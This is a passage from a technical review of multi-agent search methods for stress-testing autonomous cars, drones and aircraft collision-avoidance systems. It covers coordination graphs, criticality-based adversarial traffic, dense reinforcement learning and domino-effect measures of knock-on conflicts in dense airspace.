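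Removing B created a table over A and C, which had no edge between them at the start. Such tables grow quickly with the number of neighbours. Removing a drone with 12 neighbours, each with ten choices, creates a table with 10^12 entries. The order of removal also matters. If the only edges connect one central agent to all the others, removing the outer agents first needs only small tables, while removing the central agent first creates a table over all the others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that two sweeps of messages are enough on any graph without cycles.

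The time for one round of Max-Plus grows only linearly with the number of edges. A user can also stop it after any round and still get a joint choice, whereas elimination has to finish first.

### How the messages fit into the tree

Each node of the search tree stores the averages for single agents and connected pairs, along with visit counts. In each iteration, Max-Plus uses these averages to pick a joint choice, the simulator carries it out, and the algorithm updates the averages for the choices that occurred.

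MCTS also needs a bonus for rarely tried choices. The usual bonus depends on how often the search has tried the whole joint choice, a count that does not split into parts for agents and edges. Choudhury and colleagues therefore use a rule of thumb that gives each agent's choice a bonus based on its own visit count, and they can give each pair of choices a similar bonus. On a graph with cycles, adding the pair bonus to the messages in every round would count it repeatedly, about four times over twelve rounds in a triangle, so they add it only after the last round. In tests with four agents, the bonus for single agents was enough and the pair bonus made little difference.

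### Results with 32 computers and 48 drones

The first benchmark, SysAdmin, is a network of computers. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to die. At each step, every agent decides whether to reboot its own machine. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses the process it was running. The team earns a point for each process that finishes.

On a computer with 128 GB of memory, plain MCTS over joint choices ran out of memory with more than 8 agents. With 32 agents in a ring and 16,000 iterations, Max-Plus took about 16 seconds per decision and variable elimination took about 35. Plain MCTS was the fastest of the three for small teams.

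Later tests weaken the 2021 paper's conclusion that Max-Plus strictly dominates variable elimination in the trade-off between performance and time. In *Scalable Online Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs*, Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues (2022) varied the settings of both methods on the 32-agent ring. The average return of variable elimination ranged from about 30 to 60 and was highest with a large exploration constant. Max-Plus stayed between 46 and 47 whatever the settings, so well-tuned variable elimination was clearly better on this problem, though slower.

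In the second benchmark, each drone on a grid flies to one of four vehicles and boards it. A drone has ten choices: moving in one of eight directions, staying put or boarding. It loses points for coming too close to another drone or trying to board at the same time as one. An edge connects two drones if they are heading for the same vehicle or are within a set distance of each other, so the graph changes as they move.

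Each of the 48 drones has 11.8 neighbours on average, so there are 48 × 11.8 / 2 ≈ 283 edges. The search stores 48 × 10 = 480 values for single drones and about 283 × 100 = 28,300 for neighbouring pairs. The table compares these totals with the number of joint choices.

| Team | Choices per agent | Joint choices | Values per tree node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 machines in a ring | 2 | 256 | 48 |
| 32 machines in a ring | 2 | 4.3 billion | 192 |
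| 8 drones | 10 | 100 million | about 1,040 |
| 48 drones | 10 | 10^48 | about 28,800 |

Max-Plus solved the task with 48 drones, using 24,000 iterations. With eight drones, it took about 1 second, while variable elimination took 40. With larger teams, variable elimination ran out of memory. It scales poorly here because all drones with the same destination share edges with one another, and Choudhury and colleagues' implementation stores a value for every combination of choices within such a group. Forty-eight drones form four groups of about 12, and a group of 12 requires 10^12 values.

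The pair averages are usable because the search can sample each pair of choices many times. If it spread its 24,000 iterations evenly, it would try each pair at the root 240 times but leave almost all of the 10^48 joint choices untried.

When Choudhury and colleagues raised the number of message rounds from 1 to 40 with eight drones, the return generally improved but sometimes fell. They suspect the results were uneven because the graph has many cycles, which also change over time.

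Max-Plus reduces the choices at each node but not the number of nodes. Once 48 drones have moved, the search will rarely reach the same joint situation again, so the deeper nodes probably get few visits. A planner can still work under these conditions because it carries out only its first joint move and then searches again. The drone searches extended only ten steps ahead, while the ACAS X encounters lasted up to 50. A failure search could also fix its disturbances one step at a time, but if an early turn causes a collision only 30 steps later, the search may not choose that turn and could not go back to it.

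### Adversaries in place of delivery drones

If the agents' disturbances are independent, the log-probability part of the AST reward fits the graph exactly, because each agent's log-probability can go into its own term Q_i. For the current step, the search can take these values directly from the disturbance model instead of estimating them from runs.

In the delivery problem, the simulator returns a separate reward for each drone, and an edge's average uses only the rewards of its two drones. In stress testing, the miss distance and the failure bonus apply to the whole scene and are not divided among the drones. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme that suits this case better. Each edge keeps an average of the total return over all runs in which its two agents made a given pair of choices, and the search combines the edges'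 predictions with equal weights. These averages are noisier because they also reflect what the other agents happened to do.

The tested system also connects agents that would otherwise not interact. Suppose an automated car brakes for a pedestrian on its left, and a driver 40 metres behind looks away and runs into the car. The driver's inattention causes a crash only because the pedestrian made the car brake. But the pedestrian and the driver are far apart and never react to each other, so a graph based on distance would have no edge between them.

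Choudhury and colleagues rely on an expert to draw the graph, which works for deliveries because the planner knows which drones must coordinate. Someone testing a black box often does not know which agents affect each other through it. A cautious tester could connect all agents within range of the tested system's sensors. For 12 agents with ten choices each, the graph would have 66 edges and need only 6,720 stored values. But it would contain many triangles, so Max-Plus would have no guarantee, and variable elimination would start with a table of 10^11 entries.

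Even a graph with every possible edge can miss a failure that depends on three agents at once, as the three ACAS X aircraft that all stayed level illustrate. Suppose the disturbances of each pair determine only which of the two is to pass above the other, and the search has tried all eight combinations of agreements equally often. Two of the eight form a circle and lead to a near-collision. One of these is among the four combinations in which A passes above B, and the other is among the four in which B passes above A. The average for this pair is therefore the same either way, as it is for the other two pairs, so the sum of the pair values does not favor a circle.

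Adding a term for each group of three would solve this. With 30 agents and three choices each, the 4,060 groups need about 110,000 values. These are easy to store, but the search would need more runs to estimate them well.

No published AST study appears to use a coordination graph. Koren and colleagues list MCTS and trust region policy optimisation, a method for training neural networks, as ways to run the search. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), which looks for collisions of an automated car, also uses MCTS. It is therefore unknown whether Max-Plus would find more failures than joint random seeds with the same number of runs. The three-aircraft encounters would be a good first test, because with so few agents the tester could also run exact elimination and see how much worse the choices from approximate messages are.

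### Single-agent values and changes by two agents

Some newer searches don't use a hand-drawn graph. *MALinZero* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2025) treats the return as a sum of one value for each agent's choice, with no pair terms. For 48 drones with ten choices each, this takes only 480 values. MALinZero did better than earlier methods on StarCraft combat tasks and on small games in which the agents choose once and share a payoff.

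A plain sum can mislead the search in the example with three drones. If the search tries all eight joint choices equally often, A's turn adds −2 + 5/2 = 0.5 on average, B's adds 2 and C's adds −0.5. The sum is then highest when only A and B turn, which has a true value of 1 instead of 2. The error is likely to be worse in a failure search, because unusual disturbances are rare in runs drawn from the disturbance model. If each drone turns in only 10% of runs, the averages for all three turns are negative, and the sum is highest when every drone stays on course. MALinZero partly corrects for this by penalising underestimates of high returns more heavily than overestimates.

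Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NonZero*, keep a short list of joint choices at each node and extend it by changing one or two agents at a time. To find pairs that pay off only together, they compute

value with both changes − value with the first only − value with the second only + value with neither.

For turns by A and B, starting with all three drones on course, this gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 5, which is the value of the edge between them. The search can therefore add the joint turn by A and B to its list, although each turn alone looks bad. A turn by C then raises the value from 1 to 2. If the simulator can repeat a run with one or two disturbances changed, a tester could use the same calculation to find which agents need an edge.

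This method guarantees only that changing the choices of one or two agents would not noticeably improve the joint choice it finds. It can miss a failure that requires three agents to change at once if changing any two of them brings no gain.

### Agents that choose in turn

Another approach splits each joint choice into a series of single choices. For ten pedestrians with three choices each, the tree has ten levels with three branches per node, instead of one level with 59,049 branches. The number of complete combinations is the same, but the search can abandon a poor partial combination early. Choosing in sequence also suits the conditional models of pedestrians who influence each other.

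Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *A Value Based Parallel Update MCTS Method for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision Making* that most earlier tree searches for cooperating cars used such a sequence or split the task into parts, and warn that this can miss better joint strategies. The risk is greatest if the search fixes each agent's choice before considering the next. Drone A would then stay on course, because turning is worthwhile only if B turns too. A search that keeps both of A's branches open can still find the joint turn, but it may take many runs, because the average for A's turn stays low until the search has paired it with B's turn often enough.

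Choudhury and colleagues describe Dec-MCTS, in which each robot searches over its own actions and shares a compressed version of its search tree with the others. They point out that Dec-MCTS chooses the next state directly, so it does not apply when the outcome of an action also depends on chance.

### Learning about many joint choices from one run

Han and colleagues keep the full set of joint choices and try to learn more from each run. Their scene has two controlled cars and four others on a three-lane road. Each controlled car can speed up, slow down or keep its speed while changing lanes or staying in its lane, which gives nine choices per car and 81 joint choices.

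If a run shows that a manoeuvre is dangerous for one car, the search also lowers its estimates for joint choices in which that car makes a similar manoeuvre, whatever the other car does. In one example, a single bad run changes the estimates for 24 of the 81 joint choices. Each indirect update counts for only a hundredth as much as a direct one, so the search can still return to a choice whose estimate it lowered by mistake. In one decision, the first 18 runs of standard MCTS all ended in collisions. With the indirect updates, the search more than doubled its average depth within the same 200 runs.

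A failure search would instead raise the estimates for similar disturbances after a collision. It should be much more careful about learning from harmless runs. Nearly all runs are harmless, including many that are one small change away from a collision, so lowering the estimates for everything similar to them could cause the search to miss failures. Han and colleagues also base similarity on how little a choice changes the time to a collision within 0.1 seconds, but over longer steps the same manoeuvres may have very different effects.

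### A separate tree for each pair

Galesloot and colleagues study teams of agents that cannot see the full state of the world. In one version of their method, each edge of the coordination graph has its own search tree, which records only what the two agents joined by that edge have done and observed. They handled a firefighting problem with 64 agents, up from 10 with earlier methods, and a rock-sampling problem with 6, up from 2.

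These separate trees could help with the deeper nodes of a failure search. With three choices per agent, a pair has 9^3 = 729 possible histories after three steps, whereas 30 agents together have about 9 × 10^42, so the search would return to the same pair history many times. But the same pair history can occur in very different scenes, depending on what the other 28 agents did, and its average is taken over all of them. Galesloot and colleagues also maintain a weighted set of guesses about the hidden state, which is unnecessary in AST if it can reset the simulator and replay the same disturbances.

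*Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) presents a method closer to the one that solves a junction in pairs. It plans for one team against another, where a tree over all joint choices would be too large. It first solves games between small sub-teams, then uses the solutions to decide which joint choices to add to the tree and how to value the tree's leaf positions.

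### Boeing's patent application

*Aircraft Control System Failure Event Search* (Romani de Oliveira, Gámiz and Matsumoto, 2025), a Boeing patent application, describes an MCTS that looks for the sequence of events with the highest probability of failure, such as a mid-air collision, a stall or a hard landing. The search space consists of inputs to the aircraft's control system, such as the steering angle or whether the autopilot is on, and can include the actions of air traffic controllers and ground crew.

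The search sorts continuous inputs into ranges and samples combinations of them. It scores each sample with a measure such as the miss distance between two aircraft, and divides the space into branches based on the distribution of scores. It can then narrow the space to a box around the branch most likely to end in a failure and repeat the process.

The application also describes a "multi-agent system model", a set of learned models that imitate people such as pilots and controllers. The search uses it to recalculate the probability of each event. It makes the simulated people more realistic but does not split the search by agent. The box has one dimension for every input, so halving the range of each of 30 inputs leaves about a billionth of the original space. This narrows the search quickly but can exclude a failure that needs a different combination of inputs.

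## One vehicle in a stream of traffic: choosing which agents to disturb

A search can simulate a whole stream of traffic with few choices to make if it controls only one vehicle. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) does this on street maps of Hong Kong. At each step, MCTS picks a steering angle and an acceleration for one vehicle. The other cars, trucks and bicycles follow an extended Intelligent Driver Model and react to the controlled vehicle.

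Li and colleagues selected four zones with many accidents and filled them with random traffic in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. The reward includes a bonus for collisions, which is larger for new kinds of collision, and two realism terms. One penalises harsh acceleration, sharp turns and drifting from the middle of the lane. The other uses standard measures of how close vehicles are to a collision. The method has no disturbance model, so the realism terms replace the log-probability, and the collisions it finds are not necessarily the most probable ones.

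| Steered vehicle, 2,000 runs | Searches that found a collision | Different collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the realism terms | 85% | 428 |
| Search without them | 75.6% | 381 |
| No search, ordinary driving model | 0% | 0 |

Without the realism terms, the search used all kinds of dangerous manoeuvres about equally often. With them, it mostly used hard braking, which Li and colleagues consider closer to how real collisions happen. The terms also raised the number of collisions, though the reason is less obvious. Perhaps they steer the search away from wild swerves early on, leaving more iterations for the remaining manoeuvres.

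The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the streets are safe. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* that SUMO's default driving models cannot be used for safety tests because their designers made them crash-free. The model in the Hong Kong study probably behaves similarly. Li and colleagues also used the ordinary driving model in place of a particular automated car, so the collisions show which manoeuvres that model cannot cope with.

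The search steers the same vehicle for the whole run, which works when any collision with that vehicle counts as a failure. But a tester with one automated car among dozens of others first has to find out which of the others could cause it to crash, and when.

### Ranking the vehicles around the tested car

Time to collision, the simplest common measure, is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and 2 m/s faster has a time to collision of 15 seconds. Li and colleagues use this measure in their second realism term, together with the deceleration a driver would need to avoid the crash. Some methods use distance alone. *AuthSim* (2025) switches between attacking vehicles during a run, and when no vehicle meets its main rule, it picks the one nearest the tested car.

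Both measures describe the current situation and ignore what a driver might do next. A car in the next lane at the same speed has no time to collision at all, but it may cut in. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, therefore score each possible manoeuvre u of vehicle i in situation s by its criticality,

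V_i(u | s) = P(u | s) × P(A_i | s, u).

The first factor is the probability of the manoeuvre in normal traffic. The second is the probability that it leads to A_i, a crash between vehicle i and the tested car. A vehicle's score is the sum of the product of these two factors over all its manoeuvres.

In an invented example, vehicle A drives 30 metres ahead of the tested car and is 2 m/s slower. Vehicle B is in the next lane, 8 metres ahead, at the same speed as the tested car. Vehicle C follows 6 metres behind the tested car and is 3 m/s faster. Manoeuvres that cannot lead to a crash add nothing to the score, so the table leaves them out.

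| Vehicle | Time to collision | Manoeuvre | Probability in traffic | Probability of a crash | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 s | brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| B | none | cuts in | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| B | none | cuts in and brakes | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| C | 2 s | fails to slow down | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

Vehicle C is the most dangerous by time to collision or distance, but B is the most dangerous by criticality. B's total criticality of 0.0005 is ten times C's because drivers cut in far more often than they fail to slow down behind another car.

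The tester doesn't know the second factor, since the tested car is a black box. Feng and colleagues estimated it by using a standard driving model in place of the car, one that reacts roughly as an automated car might. For one car following another, they computed the crash probabilities by reinforcement learning in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. For other situations, they predicted the next manoeuvre of both vehicles and then used the crash probabilities from the car-following case.

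### Changing fewer than two manoeuvres in a hundred

In each one-second step of the 2021 test environment, only the vehicle with the highest score can depart from normal behaviour, and only if that score exceeds a threshold. All others keep drawing their manoeuvres from a traffic model built on recorded driving in Michigan. The left-turn study also disturbed one car per step.

With probability ε, the selected vehicle behaves as in normal traffic, and otherwise it picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to the manoeuvre's criticality. With ε = 0.5, vehicle B in the example cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.405 instead of 0.01. To correct for this, a crash after such a cut-in counts as only 0.01/0.405, or about one fortieth, of a crash. With these weights, the estimated crash rate is right on average even if the stand-in is a poor model of the tested car, although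 the test then takes longer.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars on a highway. They changed 6.5 of the more than 350 manoeuvres nearby vehicles made per mile (1.7%) in tests of the first car, and 5.4 (1.5%) in tests of the second. The first car crashed about once in 513,000 miles, roughly as often as human drivers on highways. Measuring that rate to within about 30% took 500 times fewer tests than in normal traffic. The second car crashed a third as often, and measuring its rate took about 6,000 times fewer tests. The 6,000 figure is rough, because repeated experiments with three values of ε needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, compared with 23,200 in the main experiment.

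Disturbing few manoeuvres also keeps the weights from varying too widely. If a tester changes the probabilities of every vehicle in every step, the variance of the estimate is at least P²(e^D − 1), where P is the crash rate and D measures how far the changed probabilities are from the ideal ones. D grows in proportion to the number of vehicles times the number of steps. If each manoeuvre adds 0.01 to D, thirty vehicles over 50 steps give D = 15 and a variance of at least 3.3 million times P². Changing only five manoeuvres gives D = 0.05 and lowers this bound to about 0.05 times P². However, Feng and colleagues prove that selective changes add a second term to the variance, and this term is near zero only if the crash hardly depends on the unchanged manoeuvres.

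The aim here is to estimate the crash rate, whereas AST looks for the most probable crash. But the simulation records how probable every manoeuvre is in normal driving, so a tester could also sort the crashes by probability to look for a good starting point for AST.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The 2021 method uses a fixed rule for how often the selected vehicle attacks. A neural network could learn how often to attack, but crashes are so rare that nearly all of its training data would come from moments when the other vehicles' actions make no difference. These moments add noise to the training signal without adding information.

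Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips uncritical moments during training. A moment is uncritical if no manoeuvre of the surrounding vehicles would change the expected outcome. The method joins the remaining moments as if each followed directly on the last. This leaves the average training signal unchanged. Under an assumption that is plausible early in training, the signal's variance shrinks at least in proportion to the share of moments that remain.

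Their first experiment resembles AST. A network steered the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car, each choosing from 33 manoeuvres, which gives 1.4 × 10^12 joint choices every tenth of a second. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise, with no term for probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version discarded 80.5% of all runs and 99.3% of all steps, and learned to cause crashes more often. In one crash, a vehicle ahead cut in and made the tested car brake. After 28 uncritical steps, another vehicle changed lanes from behind and collided with the tested car. The cut-in and the lane change are adjacent in the edited data, so credit for the crash easily reaches the cut-in.

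To measure crash rates, Feng and colleagues again use the criticality score to choose one vehicle at a time. The network learns only the probability that the chosen vehicle attacks. The table gives the number of tests needed to reach a precision of about 30%.

| Test in the 2023 study | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
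| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The tests in the last two rows used a real car, controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware, on an empty track with virtual vehicles around it. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model for these tests to keep the number of laps manageable, so the larger speed-ups are not comparable with the others. The counts exclude the training, which ran on 500 processor cores.

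Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, used selectively adversarial traffic to test a newer system, Autoware.Universe, on simulated city streets. They estimated 3.01 × 10^−3 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found that the software stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a problem its developers then fixed. However, ordinary simulation would also expose a car that crashes every 330 miles, and selecting which vehicle to disturb and when saves the most simulation time when the tested car rarely crashes.

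### Critical moments labelled by people

AST itself can use a learned score for critical moments. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* simulates a three-lane highway with 40 vehicles and uses tree search to control the eight nearest to the tested car. Each of the eight can speed up, brake, keep going or change lanes to either side, which gives 5^8 = 390,625 joint choices. Li and colleagues list this study among those with one to five agents, although the search controls eight.

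Drivers' choices depend on one another, and no probability model of them was available, so the reward uses a score for the danger of the current moment instead of a log-probability. One version calculates this score from the tested car's own estimates of future reward, as the gap between its best action and the average of all its actions. This gap can be misleading. It is large when the car follows another at a safe distance with vehicles on both sides, because only one action is good, and small just before an unavoidable crash, because all actions are equally bad.

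In the other version, people label moments as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learns to predict their labels. When its predictions are uncertain, the reward gives more weight to the distance to the car ahead. From one starting situation, the median share of steps in which the tested car broke formal safe-driving rules rose from 21% with distance alone to 32% with the human labels. The gap between actions brought only a slight improvement.

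The labels lead to failures in which the tested car itself drives badly for longer, which are useful to an engineer, but the search is no longer biased toward likely failures. The search also always steers the eight nearest vehicles, rather than using the score to choose them.

### A vehicle that never touches the tested car

The 2021 criticality score counts only crashes between the tested car and the vehicle being scored. Suppose the tested car drives in the right lane of a highway, with a van slightly ahead in the middle lane and a taxi further ahead in the left lane. In the next second, the taxi cuts in front of the van with probability 0.01. If it does, the van swerves to the right with probability 0.2. If the van swerves, it hits the tested car with probability 0.1. The van swerves only if the taxi cuts in front of it.

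The cut-in leads to a crash with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, but the taxi's score is zero because the taxi never touches the tested car. Looking further ahead would not help, because the later crash would count towards the van's score (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002) and the search would select the van at a moment when steering it achieves nothing.

After the taxi has cut in by chance, the van's score rises to 0.02 and the search correctly selects the van. If a selected vehicle carries out the dangerous manoeuvre half the time, the crash occurs in 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 of runs, or one in 2,000. If the search had selected the taxi too, the crash would occur in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 of runs, or one in 40. The estimated crash rate is still right on average, but the taxi's manoeuvre is the kind of neglected influence that the second term of the variance measures.

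The score has to measure how much the probability of a crash depends on the vehicle's choice of manoeuvre. In the example, that probability is 0.02 if the taxi cuts in and 0 if it doesn't, while for the van it is 0.0002 whatever the van does in that first second. Counting every crash of the tested car, whoever hits it, would not distinguish the two, because the sum over a vehicle's manoeuvres is then the total probability of a crash, which is the same for all vehicles (0.0002 in the example).

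Dense reinforcement learning defines an uncritical moment this way in theory, but in practice Feng and colleagues identify critical moments with a measure that covers only about the next second. If the van takes two seconds to reach the tested car, training may discard the moment of the cut-in.

Feng and colleagues justify selecting one vehicle at a time by noting that 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving only one or two vehicles. This figure may understate the role of other vehicles, because one that contributes to a crash but drives on unharmed, such as a taxi, may not appear in the crash record. Selecting one vehicle at a time can still produce crashes that involve several. In a crash from the 2021 study, the tested car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle that had cut in, then hit another that was also cutting in. The method could find this crash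 because each vehicle threatened the tested car directly.

### Scoring several vehicles together

A score for a pair of vehicles, like the pair values in a coordination graph, can capture a danger that neither vehicle poses alone. The table shows how many crash probabilities a search would have to estimate at each step if it considered the eight nearest vehicles and 33 manoeuvres for each.

| Vehicles scored together | Groups | Joint manoeuvres per group | Estimates per step |
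|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 264 |
| 2 | 28 | 1,089 | 30,492 |
| 3 | 56 | 35,937 | 2 million |
| 8 | 1 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^12 |

Scoring pairs is practical if each estimate comes from a quick formula or a trained network, but hardly so if each needs its own simulation. Even a pair score misses the taxi if it covers only what both vehicles do in the same second, because the van reacts later. The estimate has to extend until the van reacts.

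Working backwards takes fewer estimates. The search first looks for a vehicle that would hit the tested car if it made some manoeuvre, however unlikely that manoeuvre currently is. In the example, this is the van. The search then checks which of the other seven vehicles could make the van's manoeuvre more likely. This takes 264 + 7 × 33 = 495 estimates and finds the taxi. The search would miss a vehicle that affects only the taxi, unless it went back another step.

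A network can also score the whole scene at once. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for small teams of learned agents. In one test, three predators have to catch a prey within a time limit. The network receives the positions of all agents and obstacles in the first five frames, 60 numbers in total, and predicts whether the predators will fail. Yang and colleagues first train it on data from another version of the agents, then retrain it during testing on results from the agents under test.

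After 150,000 tests, 35% of the scenes that the network flagged ended in a failure, up from 6% at the start. But the share of all failures that it flagged fell from 56% to 10%, because it had concentrated on a few easily recognised kinds. When a fifth of the test scenes came from ordinary random sampling, 25% of the flagged scenes ended in a failure, and the network flagged 24% of all failures. Random scenes also ensure that the test can eventually reach every failure, including those the network scores as harmless. Such a network can identify dangerous scenes but not which agent to disturb. Yang and colleagues also expect their way of selecting scenes to work less well when the number of inputs is very large.

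## Knock-on conflicts in dense drone and aircraft traffic

Avoidance software can cause an accident when it turns an aircraft away from one neighbour and towards another. Air traffic researchers call this the domino effect. They define a conflict as a prediction that two aircraft will come closer than the required separation within a set look-ahead time if both hold course. A knock-on conflict arises only because an aircraft manoeuvred to avoid an earlier conflict.

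### How one sidestep creates a second conflict

In an invented example, three drones each fly at 10 metres per second at the same altitude and must stay at least 50 metres apart. Drone A flies east. B flies west towards it on the same line, starting 600 metres away. C also flies west, on a parallel line 80 metres to A's right, and starts 680 metres ahead of A. After ten seconds, A begins to move 60 metres to its right to let B pass. It returns to its old line once B is 100 metres behind.

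| Drones in the test | What happens | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A moves right and B flies past | 60 m |
| A and C | both hold course | 80 m |
| B and C | both hold course in the same direction | 113 m |
| A, B and C | A moves right for B and meets C | 20 m, unless A or C manoeuvres again |

All three pair tests pass. When A is tested alone with C, nothing makes it leave its line, so it never gets in C's way. A tester could start A 60 metres further right, but A could then move left into empty sky, where B would be in the full scene.

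A and C would not have come into conflict if A had flown straight on. In contrast, the three ACAS X aircraft that all waited for each other were on a collision course from the start.

C causes a knock-on conflict if its line is between 50 and 110 metres to A's right. If it were closer, it would have been in conflict with A even without the sidestep. This strip is as wide as A's 60-metre sidestep, so larger manoeuvres and denser traffic produce more knock-on conflicts. Software that checks every neighbour before choosing a side would send A to the left here, but in dense traffic another drone may be there too. C may also move right to avoid A and meet a fourth drone, which continues the chain.

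### The domino effect parameter

To measure this, researchers simulate the same traffic twice, once with avoidance switched off and once with it on. The domino effect parameter (DEP) is

DEP = (conflicts with avoidance on) / (conflicts with avoidance off) − 1.

Sunil, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2018), in *CAMDA*, interpret the domino effect parameter (DEP) as the number of knock-on conflicts per original conflict. The three drones have one conflict with avoidance off and two with it on, so their DEP is 1.

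The DEP measures the net change in conflicts when avoidance is turned on. Suppose 100 conflicts occur with avoidance off. With it on, 12 of them never arise because the aircraft have moved elsewhere, and 30 new ones appear. The total is 118 and the DEP is 0.18. If only five new ones appeared, the total would be 93 and the DEP would be −0.07, so a negative DEP does not rule out new conflicts. Some new conflicts are also chance meetings on the changed routes.

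Sunil, Maas and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace*, suggest that values can be negative because their avoidance method spreads the traffic out, leaving fewer pairs on course to meet. The method makes aircraft repel each other like equal electric charges.

They also show when chains of conflicts grow without limit. Suppose each avoidance manoeuvre leads to E new conflicts on average, and each of those needs its own manoeuvre. One original conflict then leads to an average total of 1 + E + E² + … = 1/(1 − E) conflicts, including itself. If avoidance has no other effect on the number of conflicts, the DEP is E/(1 − E), which is 0.11 for E = 0.1, 1 for E = 0.5 and 9 for E = 0.9, and at E = 1 the average total is infinite.

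### Values at several densities

Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Airspace Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Separation*, studied free flight, in which aircraft take direct routes and keep themselves apart without a controller. They simulated between 25 and 1,000 aircraft at a time, all at one altitude, in a square of 500 by 500 nautical miles. For a traffic density ρ, their formula is

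DEP ≈ ρ / (ρ_max − ρ),

where ρ_max is the density at which chains never end. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles | 2.5 miles' separation, 5 minutes' look-ahead | 2.5 miles, 2.5 minutes | 5 miles, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 1.24 |

The simulations agreed well with the formula at a separation of 2.5 miles, where ρ_max is about 147 with the longer look-ahead and 295 with the shorter one. At 5 miles, the formula gives a ρ_max of 72, but the estimate from the simulations was about twice that. Sunil and colleagues attribute the difference to avoidance manoeuvres that pushed aircraft out of the simulated area, where the simulator deleted them before they could have further conflicts. A failure search in a small simulated area could miss long chains for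 the same reason. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010) instead models an endless stream of aircraft, so a chain of any length can appear.

The values are also rough because the formula depends on how long the simulation counts conflicts. With the one-hour count used here, ρ_max is 147, but with a very long count it would fall to about 86.

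Halving the look-ahead time more than halves the DEP at the highest density, but that doesn't make the traffic safer. After each change of course, the software checks a new strip of airspace for conflicts. At 550 knots, a five-minute look-ahead makes this strip about 46 nautical miles long. A shorter look-ahead shortens the strip, so the software finds fewer conflicts but has less time to resolve them.

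The 2018 study by Sunil and colleagues added climbing and descending aircraft. When aircraft could avoid each other only by changing their vertical speed, ρ_max was a third of what it was with horizontal avoidance. Aircraft fly much closer together vertically than horizontally, so a climb or descent is more likely to bring an aircraft near another one.

City traffic can be far denser. *The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity* (Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) describes simulations of personal aircraft over an invented city of 1,600 square nautical miles, run as part of the Metropolis project. The simulations covered four densities, from 2,625 to 4,875 aircraft in the air at once, with a required separation of 250 metres horizontally and 150 feet vertically.

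| Airspace design | How aircraft fly | DEP as traffic increases |
|---|---|---|
| Full Mix | direct routes at any altitude | negative at first, then positive |
| Layers | direct routes, with a 45-degree range of headings at each altitude | rises but stays negative |
| Zones | one-way rings and spokes around the centre | negative at first, then positive, with a steep rise above 4,125 aircraft |

Even the lightest traffic here had about 400 times as many aircraft per square mile as the densest traffic in the 2017 study, though they were spread over many altitudes. The DEP was still negative, so density alone does not determine the number of knock-on conflicts. The required separation, the look-ahead time and the arrangement of the routes also matter.

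A later project, NLR's *Metropolis 2*, simulated up to 5,000 drones over Vienna in one hour. The safest design, which also had the highest capacity, combined central flight planning on the ground with avoidance in the air.

### Stress tests of ACAS sXu with two drones

The avoidance software in these traffic studies looks one to five minutes ahead, while collision avoidance is the last layer of protection and acts when a collision is less than about a minute away. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones, uses lower vertical speeds in its climb and descent instructions than those for airliners, and compensates by also instructing drones to turn.

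In a January 2022 conference paper, *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues applied AST to a prototype. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically, a volume about 670 times smaller than that of an NMAC for airliners. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning performed significantly better than tree search. The team also varied how the aircraft moved and coordinated.

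*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) adds that the adversary sets each pilot's turn rate, vertical speed and forward acceleration, and that the pilots obey ACAS sXu after one second, compared with five seconds in the airliner tests. The trained adversary caused a failure in 97% of cases. This figure measures how effective the adversary is at causing failures, not how often drones would nearly collide in ordinary flight.

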